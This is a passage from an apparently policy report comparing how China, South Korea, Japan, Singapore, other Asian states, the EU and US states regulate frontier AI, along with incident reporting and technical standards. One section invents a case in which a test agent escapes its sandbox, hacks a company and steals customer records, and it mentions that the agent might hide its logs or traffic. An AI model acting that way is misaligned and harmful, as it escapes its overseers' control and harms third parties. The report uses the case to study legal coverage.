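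The warning is one sentence in a long essay. It follows passages on deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the essay presents it as more alarming than any of them. Qing Yuan then calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response, and red lines that nobody may cross. Qing Yuan also wants industry to have room to experiment, opposes imposing a single regulatory model on every country, and does not propose slowing AI development.

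In July *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a comment on the journal's website, discussed the Hugging Face break-in. It had already called for the same combination of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, and urged leading companies to fit their models with the necessary guardrails. It reported a growing view that loss of control was a real risk, but also included the computer scientist Yann LeCun's doubts. By November the journal was stating the danger in its own pages without including a sceptic's view, though its policy proposals had changed much less.

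### A turn towards frontier safety, or mainly content control?

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. But the essay fits what more senior figures have said. In July, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

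Several Chinese specialists had already seen a shift in version 2.0 of the framework. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" from preventing individual risks to keeping the technology under human control. The commentary appeared on the CAC's website. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, a US research institute that warns about superhuman AI, collects similar statements, including one from Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

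The argument that China's AI rules are mainly about content control rests on what the government enforces. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that control over politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and did not expect that to change. CSET likewise reads the national standards as a response to leaders' worries about output the party finds objectionable. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also put social order first when he wrote about AI in September 2026. His first concern was deepfakes and influence operations that could undermine social stability, followed by cyber threats. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that he did not mention human extinction.

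Those who see a turn rely mostly on speeches, essays and guidance, while the sceptics rely mostly on the rules a company must follow to launch a product. The sceptics have the better evidence on what China requires today. The best argument for a turn is that Chinese guidance can become binding quickly. The first framework appeared in September 2024, TC260 drafted a plan in January 2025 for the standards the framework would need, and the labelling rules were in force by September 2025.

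Officials have acted more slowly on the frontier risks in Version 2.0. More than a year after its publication, they have issued guidelines on agents but apparently no compulsory test for weapons knowledge or loss of control. The CAC could add such a test without creating a new licensing system, since developers already send it test results before they launch a chatbot. To cover models that companies keep internal, China would have to extend this duty beyond launches, which would probably require the new law.

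## What do South Korea, Japan, Singapore and other Asian states require?

Outside China, Asian governments ask much less of frontier developers than the EU does, and they have no common approach. South Korea has a binding law with a compute threshold, and Japan has a law without fines. Singapore publishes voluntary guidance and testing tools.

| | Main text | Date | Binding on companies? | Duties specific to frontier models |
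|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force 22 January 2026 | Yes | Yes, from 10^26 FLOP, with two further conditions |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Fully in force 1 September 2025 | Duty to cooperate, without fines | No |
| Singapore | Model frameworks for generative AI and for agents | May 2024 and January 2026 | No | No |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force 1 March 2026 | Yes | No |
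| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Promulgated 14 January 2026 | Mostly binds the government | No |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | November 2025 | No | No |
| ASEAN | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024, expanded January 2025 | No | No |

### Which models does South Korea's law cover?

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to one. The Act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to label its output. Companies also have duties of care for "high-impact" AI, which the law defines by uses such as hiring, loan decisions and power supply (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET translation, 2025). Article 32, the only part aimed at frontier models, adds safety duties for what officials call high-performance AI.

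The government's enforcement decree, which fills in the details of the Act, limits Article 32 to models that meet all of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute to train the model.
- The model uses the most advanced AI technology.
- The model could have a widespread and significant impact on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

South Korea covers a model above its compute threshold only if the model also meets two conditions that are not based on compute. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same threshold, but there exceeding it is enough to make a model a frontier model. In the EU, exceeding a lower threshold creates a presumption that the developer has to rebut.

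Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that South Korea was the first country to set legal safety requirements for frontier AI. That is true only if the EU and California are excluded, since their rules already applied. The ministry held at the time that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Yet by May 2026 CSIS, citing Epoch AI's data, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP. The ministry may have doubted outside estimates of compute or thought that the models failed one of the other conditions. Either way, a developer has good grounds to argue that Article 32 does not apply to it.

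The think tank ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) called the compute threshold a blunt instrument and objected that the Act burdens companies with reports on their procedures when it should judge how their systems perform. The extra conditions make the threshold less blunt but make it harder to predict which systems it will cover.

The first Korean model to qualify may be state-funded. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data, and that participating companies must match its investment. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, a cautious figure for Nvidia's newest hardware, the 10,000 chips would together perform 10^26 operations in about four months.

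### What a covered developer must do

The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life cycle. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The life cycle includes training, so the duties seem to reach risks that arise before release. But the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) notes that the Act defines an AI developer as someone who develops "and provides" AI. A company that never offered its model to anyone would probably fall outside the Act.

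In August 2026 the ministry consulted on a draft notice with the missing details. According to the consultation response from BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, the draft would require a developer to report a safety incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, describe its initial response within seven days of that report, and deliver a final report within 15 days. The final report would have to explain the cause, the scale of the harm and how the company will prevent a repeat.

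BSA called these deadlines too short, pointing to the 15 days that California allows and the two to 15 days that the AI Act allows for high-risk systems. The Korean draft is also stricter than New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours and which BSA did not mention. The draft's final deadline differs even more from the one in the EU's Code of Practice, which gives developers until 60 days after they have resolved an incident.

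The group's complaint about definitions is stronger. The draft's definition of a safety incident includes cases in which a risk to someone's life, body or fundamental rights becomes real through a malfunction or something similar. South Korea's constitution counts privacy, property and honour among fundamental rights, so a company might have to file a report within 24 hours if its chatbot accused a real person of a made-up crime. BSA warned that companies might respond by assessing fewer risks.

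The draft also counts fine-tuning towards the compute total. A company that takes someone else's model over the threshold through a "substantial modification" would take on every duty under Article 32, including for training it had no part in. BSA is right that such a company could not see the original training data or test results. This should be rare, because fine-tuning has usually taken about 1% of the original compute, so the original model would already have to be just under the 10^26 threshold. More compute-intensive further training would make it more common. The EU avoids most of the problem by making a company responsible only if its modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

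Another clause lets developers leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities. This is sensible for a failed training run, but the draft does not define the term, and a developer slightly above the threshold would have an incentive to interpret it in a way that excludes more computation.

### Representatives, fines and the grace period

Foreign companies without an address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if they are large enough. The US Commerce Department's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three tests, and meeting one is enough:

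- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

A company must also appoint a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order. The representative submits the results of the safety work under Article 32 and helps the company meet its duties for high-impact AI. The revenue threshold for AI services is low enough to cover many companies that have never trained a frontier model. But a leading developer with a Korean office, such as OpenAI, doesn't need a representative.

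South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU's maximum for a large developer is 3% of worldwide turnover. A company can be fined in South Korea for failing to appoint a representative or to notify users that they are dealing with AI. If a developer breached the safety duties, the ministry would first order it to stop or correct the violation, and could fine it only for disobeying, according to VentureSquare's *The Basic AI Act*. The order could matter more than the fine, because few companies want to defy a government publicly in a market where they have customers.

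The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026, during which it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Most companies have more to do with the labelling rules than with Article 32. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026).

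### South Korea's revisions in 2026

Parliament first amended the Act before it took effect. Some of the changes came into force on 22 January 2026 and the rest on 21 July. They promote public procurement of AI and help people who have trouble using it, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), but don't address frontier risk.

A more fundamental review began in March, when the ministry convened about 50 people from universities, industry and civil society. According to BSA, one question is whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. A smaller group began drafting amendments in September and is also considering AI agents. 이 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that the ministry planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter and that the drafters may offer several alternative texts on the most contested points. BSA therefore wanted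 the ministry to postpone its notice on Article 32. This would spare companies from preparing twice but leave the safety duties without binding details for longer.

Members of South Korea's parliament have proposed changes to the AI Basic Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. That would bring South Korea closer to the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. Another bill would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance.

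On 6 November South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones. The exception is defence and security, which the Act does not cover and for which the government will prepare separate legislation, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. New frontier duties are therefore likely to come through amendments to Article 32, unless the government treats them as a matter of national security.

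### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. The Act contains no compute threshold, no required tests and no penalties. It creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet, which prepares a national AI plan.

The Act places one real obligation on companies that develop or use AI, which is to cooperate with the government's measures (Article 7). Under Article 16, those measures are collecting information about AI, analysing cases in which its misuse has infringed people's rights, and giving companies guidance, advice and information based on the findings. The government can therefore ask a frontier developer how it tested a model and advise it to add a safeguard, but the Act provides no order or fine if the developer refuses.

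Japan's law relies on companies' willingness to cooperate. Japanese ministries have long steered industries through informal advice, which companies tend to follow because they will need the ministry's goodwill later. The government can also publicise its findings, and other laws on privacy, copyright and crime still carry penalties. This approach should work reasonably well with a Japanese company that deals with the same officials for decades, but it is less clear why it would work with a developer in California.

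An early case involved xAI's chatbot Grok, which users were prompting to produce sexualised images of real people. In January 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that hosts Grok, to prevent this. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI, said the government would consider legal measures if X did not improve. X restricted the feature that month, but regulators in several other countries were also pressing it to act, and some of them could fine it. It is therefore unclear whether Japan's request would have been enough by itself.

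Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024 within an information technology agency, supplies technical knowledge for this system. It writes guides on evaluating AI systems and on red-teaming (adversarial testing), but it can't demand access to a model or block a release. It had about 30 staff in December 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a goal of expanding it to around 200. A larger institute could at least check what developers tell the government, which matters more in a system that depends on advice than in one with audits.

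That same month, the headquarters adopted guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. The Act requires such guidelines to follow the spirit of international norms, so Japan does not need another law to adopt what other governments agree on.

### Singapore's guidance and testing tools

Singapore has binding rules for some specific harms, such as deepfakes of election candidates, but no general AI law. For everything else it publishes "model frameworks". Its May 2024 framework for generative AI covers nine areas, including incident reporting, independent testing and security. It suggests that developers disclose basic safety information in a standard form, much as food companies label their products.

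The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the regulator for telecommunications and media, added a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, the day South Korea's law took effect. It is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents themselves or buy them. It recommends that they:

- assess the risks first, and limit which tools and data an agent can reach
- assign responsibility to named people, and require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions
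- test agents before launch, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards
- tell users what an agent can do, and train them to supervise it

The framework also warns that people who approve an agent's requests all day may stop reading them carefully. This advice is more practical than most AI laws. A bank that followed it would limit the damage from a misbehaving agent, whoever had trained the underlying model. But the framework gives the bank no way to find out whether the model can help build a weapon, and it doesn't require the developer to check.

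Singapore's testing tools have a similar focus. AI Verify, launched in 2022, combines a checklist of company procedures with technical tests of qualities such as fairness and robustness. Project Moonshot, launched in 2024, runs benchmarks and red-teaming on large language models. Both are open source, so any company can use them without asking the government. They are most useful for checking a finished product, such as a customer service chatbot. Testing whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge or could escape human control requires specialists, and often access to the model without its safeguards.

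The feature most relevant to harmonisation is a set of published crosswalks, which match items in one document to the corresponding items in another. In October 2023 Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one between AI Verify and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Singapore later mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, and Japan has mapped its business guidelines to NIST's framework. A company that has documented, say, its process for approving a new system can use the same evidence for both documents in a crosswalk.

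A crosswalk is an easy form of interoperability, but it has no legal force and can only connect material that appears in both documents. These texts cover AI management in general and have little on catastrophic capabilities, so a frontier developer could use every mapping and still have to do most of the work for the EU's Code separately.

### Vietnam, Taiwan, India and ASEAN

Vietnam's National Assembly passed Southeast Asia's first comprehensive AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law classifies AI systems as high, medium or low risk according to their use, and high-risk systems must be assessed before they are used. Systems already in operation generally have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The classification does not consider training compute, so a frontier model would face the stricter duties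 only as part of a high-risk product, such as a diagnostic tool for hospitals.

Taiwan's AI Basic Act, passed on 23 December 2025, applies mainly to the government. It sets principles such as safety and accountability, requires the digital ministry to develop a way of classifying risks in line with international practice, and gives agencies two years to review their own laws. It sets no fines for developers. Whether Taiwan regulates frontier models will depend on the rules its ministries write next.

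In March 2024 India's IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before releasing "under-tested" AI models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups and investors protested. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely instead on existing laws and voluntary measures. They list loss of control among the risks, and propose an incident database and a role for a national AI safety institute. In February 2026 India made labels compulsory for realistic AI-generated content, so here too the binding rules concern what the public sees.

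ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, issued a voluntary AI guide for companies and governments in February 2024. A January 2025 supplement on generative AI closely follows the nine areas of Singapore's framework. ASEAN cannot impose rules on developers, but the guide gives members without their own AI policy a common starting point. Members can also go much further, as Vietnam has with its law.

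### Why importers choose differently

Most of these countries import their frontier models, which limits their leverage over developers. A regulator in California can investigate a company whose offices and staff are in the state, while one in Hanoi can mainly threaten to block a product, which would hurt local users more than a developer with customers worldwide. Importing countries can also wait for other governments to act. When the EU or California makes a developer publish its safety framework, officials in Taipei can read it for free. Importing countries have full authority over the hospitals, banks and platforms that use AI within their borders, and most of their binding rules apply to these organisations.

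Some importers also worry more about losing access to models than about receiving unsafe ones. Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that Ha Jung-woo, who runs South Korea's presidential AI council day to day, cited the American export controls on Mythos 5 in June and warned that such controls could return at any time. He said the country must therefore keep building its own models. Strict rules would then fall hardest on the domestic developers the government is trying to help, because it can most easily enforce rules against them.

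South Korea's science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure next year and less than 30 billion on safety, a ratio of 224 to one, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Even allowing for how expensive data centres and chips are, the safety budget is small for a ministry that may soon have to judge reports on frontier models. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has said he prefers responsible development to slowing down, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026).

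The EU also imports most of its models, yet it has the strictest rules of any democracy, so importing models does not explain everything. The difference is probably the size of its market. Few developers would give up around 450 million relatively wealthy consumers to avoid writing a model report, but many could afford to leave a smaller country. Smaller countries can still make use of the EU's rules. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has published a Korean guide to the Code of Practice, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서* (최, 송 and colleagues). Korean companies that want to sell a frontier model in Europe will need to meet the duties it describes, whatever their own parliament decides about Article 32.

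## How would these rules treat the same model and the same incident?

The rules are most alike for a very large model from a rich American company, and differ much more for anything smaller. The table shows this with three invented models, listing what each developer must file or publish by the day of release. In this example, the developers finish the models in early 2027, when New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's are in force, and the rules otherwise stay as they were in December 2026. Each developer wants to offer a chatbot in every jurisdiction, and the developers of A and B have signed the EU's Code of Practice.

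| | A: 4 × 10^26 FLOP, US firm with $10 billion in revenue | B: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, firm with $100 million in revenue | C: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, open weights, Chinese firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Systemic risk: notice to the Commission, safety framework and model report to the AI Office, plus the basic duties | Same as A | Basic duties only: copyright policy and published summary of training content |
| California | Published safety framework, and transparency report with risk assessments | Nothing | Nothing |
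| New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Nothing | Nothing |
| Illinois | Transparency report and disclosure statement (safety framework from 2028) | Nothing | Nothing |
| China | Security assessment and filing for the chatbot | Same as A | Same for the chatbot, but no filing for the weights alone |
| South Korea | Results of its safety work to the science ministry, if A meets all three conditions | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |

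"Nothing" means nothing under the frontier laws. Privacy and consumer law still apply, and in South Korea all three developers must label AI-generated output.

### Where the three models part ways

In a 100-day training run at a steady pace, A would cross the EU's threshold on the third day, after 2.5% of its training, and the American threshold on day 25. Its developer can predict this, so the notice to the Commission may be due before training starts. New York's disclosure statement may also be due by then, because the state does not allow a large developer to "develop" a frontier model without one.

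A's developer can reuse much of its paperwork. Freshfields, a law firm, expects companies that meet the EU's duties for general-purpose models to be well placed to comply with California's law. It describes the EU's approach as detailed submissions to a regulator and California's as higher-level documents for the public. A's developer could therefore write the EU version first and publish a shorter one in California. Illinois adds a small requirement that summaries of risk assessments be machine-readable, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. The Chinese filing would need separate work because it involves testing what a chatbot says about politics and history. But American developers rarely offer their chatbots in mainland China, so A's developer would probably never have to file there.

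The EU and US rules differ most for B. Its developer must give the AI Office the same framework and model report as a company with a hundred times its revenue, while the three states require nothing from it. Even if the developer used four times as much compute and passed 10^26 FLOP, its revenue is low enough that the states would require only a short transparency report and incident reports. The EU's maximum fine for B's developer is €15 million, about a sixth of its revenue, compared with 3% for A's developer.

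Cases like B are common. In May 2026, CSIS counted around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, besides the three above 10^26. Most models that the EU treated as frontier models therefore fell outside the American definition.

C faces its strictest rules at home. Its compute is half the EU's threshold, and its open licence, if the terms are free enough, exempts it from most of the EU's basic duties. The Commission could still designate C as a systemic risk, for instance if 10,000 business users in the EU had registered to use it. But a company that downloads the weights from a public website may never register, so that test works poorly for open models.

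### An agent escapes before release

Suppose A's developer tests the model's hacking skills a few weeks before release. An agent running on A finds a flaw in the test environment, gets onto the internet and breaks into a software company with customers worldwide. It copies customer records and causes $5 million of damage. Nobody is hurt, and A's weights stay where they are. The developer's staff discover all this at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027.

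| | Does the incident meet the definition? | Recipient and deadline, if it does | Main legal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, 6 March | Whether the Act covers a model still in testing |
| California | Only if the agent deceived its developer | Office of Emergency Services, 16 March | What counts as deception and as higher catastrophic risk |
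| New York | Same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services, 4 March | Same as California, and whether A has any link to the state |
| Illinois | Same as California | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 4 March | Same as California |
| China | No AI-specific duty clearly fits | None under the AI rules | Whether general cybersecurity rules reach the developer |
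| South Korea | Probably, if the law covers A | Science ministry, 2 March | Whether the law covers A before release, and whether the draft deadline survives |

The American result is the most surprising. Under the states' shared definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which did not happen here. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the damage would have to exceed $1 billion. The stolen records may well count towards that sum, since AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines property as "tangible or intangible". Even with the records included, the total is only one two-hundredth of the threshold.

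The remaining possibility is deception, which requires that the agent used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. An agent that exploits a software flaw gets around a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. If it also deleted its logs or disguised its traffic, the definition would fit better. The incident happened during a hacking test, but the law excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", and a hacking test is not designed to make a model deceive its own developer. The developer must also decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It could conclude in good faith that none of the three states requires a report when an AI agent breaks into another company.

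The California legislature partly chose this outcome. The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists an amendment that limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. But the legislature did not mean to exclude unreleased models, since the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. The case would be harder if the agent had run on a version of A less than a quarter of the way through training, because that version would not yet have used 10^26 FLOP and might not count as a frontier model.

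New York's law is further limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's law has no such express restriction, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. If A had run only on computers in California and Texas, its developer could argue that New York's law did not yet apply.

The states could still learn of the break-in from the hacked company, because all three must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, although officials would not have to review the company's report. If A's developer had promised in its safety framework to keep test agents off the internet, the attorney general could also sue the developer for breaking that promise, whether or not the escape was a reportable incident.

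### How the EU and Asian rules apply

The EU's Code fits this incident much better because developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the report must include a timeline, the harm and the parties affected, the chain of events, the model's role in it and a root cause analysis. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description of it and whether it involved internal use of the model.

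It is unclear whether the EU duty applies before release, and this is also the main dispute in the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle the question, because it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly leaves out the separate duty for general-purpose models (European Commission (2025)). Freshfields finds California's 15-day deadline similar to the EU's 15 days for high-risk systems, but under the general-purpose duty A's developer would have five days and would report to the AI Office, not to a national authority.

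South Korea's draft notice has the shortest deadline and one of the broadest definitions of an incident, since the theft of customer records could violate the constitutional right to privacy. But the developer can argue that it isn't covered, either because A doesn't meet the two conditions that don't depend on compute or because it has not yet "provided" A to anyone.

China's AI rules cover services offered to the public, and A isn't one yet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) says China has binding incident-reporting requirements, but China's general cybersecurity duties fall on network operators, so they are more likely to apply to the hacked company, if it has systems in China, than to A's developer. In the United States, the June 2026 order on voluntary testing doesn't require anyone to report the escape to the federal government, although the Commerce Department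 could respond with another export control letter.

Small changes to the facts would alter these answers. If a patient had been injured because the agent disabled a hospital's computers, all three states would require a report, even though the model's behaviour and the weakness in the test environment would be the same. If the agent had run on B, the answer under EU law would not change, but no state would require a report, though California and Illinois would encourage one. If a stranger had downloaded C and run the agent on it, C's developer would have no duty to report under Article 55, because C is not a model with systemic risk.

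A cautious company could report everywhere within 24 hours and send the details later, but it has reasons not to, since a report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Officials also can't rely on each other for reports they didn't receive themselves. California's statute lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign regulators. The AI Office could therefore receive a full account of an escape in San Francisco that California's emergency office never received.

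### What studies of the rules have found

CSIS compared the measures in nine texts. Six were US state laws or bills, including the vetoed S.B. 1047 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and a model law proposed by Anthropic. CSIS found that all nine provided for risk assessment, risk mitigation and a published safety framework. They differed on whom to regulate, which models to cover, which risks to consider and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

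The treatment of A and B fits that summary well, but the incident suggests that CSIS understates the disagreement about reporting. CSIS describes incident reporting as widely supported and concentrates on the deadlines, recommending a graduated set. Yet A's developer could accept any deadline from one to 15 days if it knew whether it had to report. Giving California the EU's deadlines would not make the escape reportable there.

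The CSIS sample is too narrow to establish that the four shared measures are an "emerging global baseline", as CSIS calls them. Two-thirds of the texts come from American states, several of which copied one another, and none comes from an Asian government. China's filing system also involves assessing a service before release, but it does not require a published safety framework.

According to CSIS, researchers at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several published company frameworks with the measures in the Code's Safety and Security chapter in a 2025 report, and found a great deal of alignment. This suggests that developers already had procedures for much of what the Code calls for.

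A company can have a written safety procedure without having a good one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and according to the study, low scores may be natural at this stage. But the scores show how two frameworks can cover every heading in the Code and still commit their companies to very little. In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute likewise judged that companies' safety practices fell below the Code's standard, particularly on independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

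### Did the EU export its rules?

One explanation for the agreement is the "Brussels effect", a term coined by the law professor Anu Bradford. The EU's market is so large that companies adopt its rules everywhere to avoid running several systems, and other governments then copy rules that their companies already follow. The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives the example of the EU's data protection law, which global companies chose to apply worldwide.

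The order of events is a problem for this explanation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, dates the first company safety policies to September 2023. Biden's executive order followed in October, before the EU's negotiators had agreed on the AI Act and almost two years before the Code appeared. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the framework the Code requires as similar to these company policies. On this point, the EU seems to have borrowed from the companies.

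The American laws also lack the features that would show they were copied from the EU's. They use Biden's threshold of 10^26 FLOP instead of the EU's 10^25, do not cover harmful manipulation, and give no official the power to bring a smaller model under the rules.

The evidence that the EU affects what companies do once a rule exists is better. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the Code required signatories to cover that risk, though the company had already been researching the subject. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. The Institute names both EU and US deadlines, so its finding supports the view that law changes behaviour but doesn't show which law was responsible. No American frontier law applies to a company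 like B's developer, so of the two, only EU law could influence it.

Some American legislators have also been willing to rely on EU rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded developers from liability for some critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. As introduced in February, it would have treated developers as meeting those conditions if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. An agreement with a federal agency could have served the same purpose. However, the law Illinois passed came from a separate bill and recognises only federal rules.

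### The same experts and companies

CSIS prefers its own explanation, which it calls "coevolution", that some of the same people worked on the texts. Besides Yoshua Bengio, it names Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the expert report behind California's law. Some campaign groups involved on both sides of the Atlantic also shared funders.

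Some researchers who compare the rules also helped design them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Marta Ziosi as a vice-chair. She also led another Oxford Martin study, *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compared company frameworks with international risk management standards. People who helped design a system of safety frameworks may be inclined to look for agreement about them, though this is no reason to distrust the findings.

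Shared authorship explains the timing and the common vocabulary better than the Brussels effect does. It also fits China, whose regulators took little part in these drafting groups and whose binding rules look least like the others. But the field is so small that anyone could find overlapping names after the fact. Shared authorship also doesn't explain why the same experts got different results. Bengio argued in Europe that companies should not "grade their own homework", and the Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions. California considered a similar requirement and dropped it.

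The companies' own practice explains more of that pattern. Leading developers had already promised in Seoul, or adopted before that, most of the measures that every text contains, so these measures required little change from them. The measures that vary would have imposed something new, such as compulsory audits, a ban on releasing models that are too dangerous, or full duties for a company as small as B's. The outcome for these measures depended on how hard the industry fought and how prepared each legislature was to resist. Within the United States, copying explains the rest. CSIS suggests that California's law became the benchmark once it had passed, and that the Massachusetts bill moved towards it as New York's had.

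## What technical standards exist for frontier models?

Hardly any technical standards deal specifically with frontier models. The EU and the three US states require developers to assess severe risks, but their laws don't specify which tests to run or which results are too dangerous. A standard could supply those details, but the AI standards published so far mostly cover how a company organises and documents its work. Each developer or testing institute therefore still chooses its own way of measuring dangerous abilities.

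*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow.

### How a standard gains legal force

A committee of experts, many of them company employees, drafts a standard, and the members of a standards body vote on it. Compliance is voluntary unless a government attaches legal consequences to the standard.

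In the EU, following a harmonised standard creates a presumption that a company meets the corresponding legal duty, so an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation can have a defence if it substantially follows guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. In China, developers follow the "recommended" standard for testing chatbots because they need the regulator to accept their filing.

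Governments can also use their power as customers. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. It became a practical requirement for many suppliers after a US executive order and later purchasing rules demanded it.

California's frontier law has a much looser link to standards. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York and Illinois have similar wording. A developer could apparently comply by describing its approach without adopting any particular standard.

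### The European route

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes most of the procedure for turning a technical text into a harmonised standard:

1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that sets out which legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. Experts draft the text. For AI, they work in JTC 21, a joint committee that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.
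3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in a stage called the public enquiry.
4. They normally vote again on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption of conformity begins only then.

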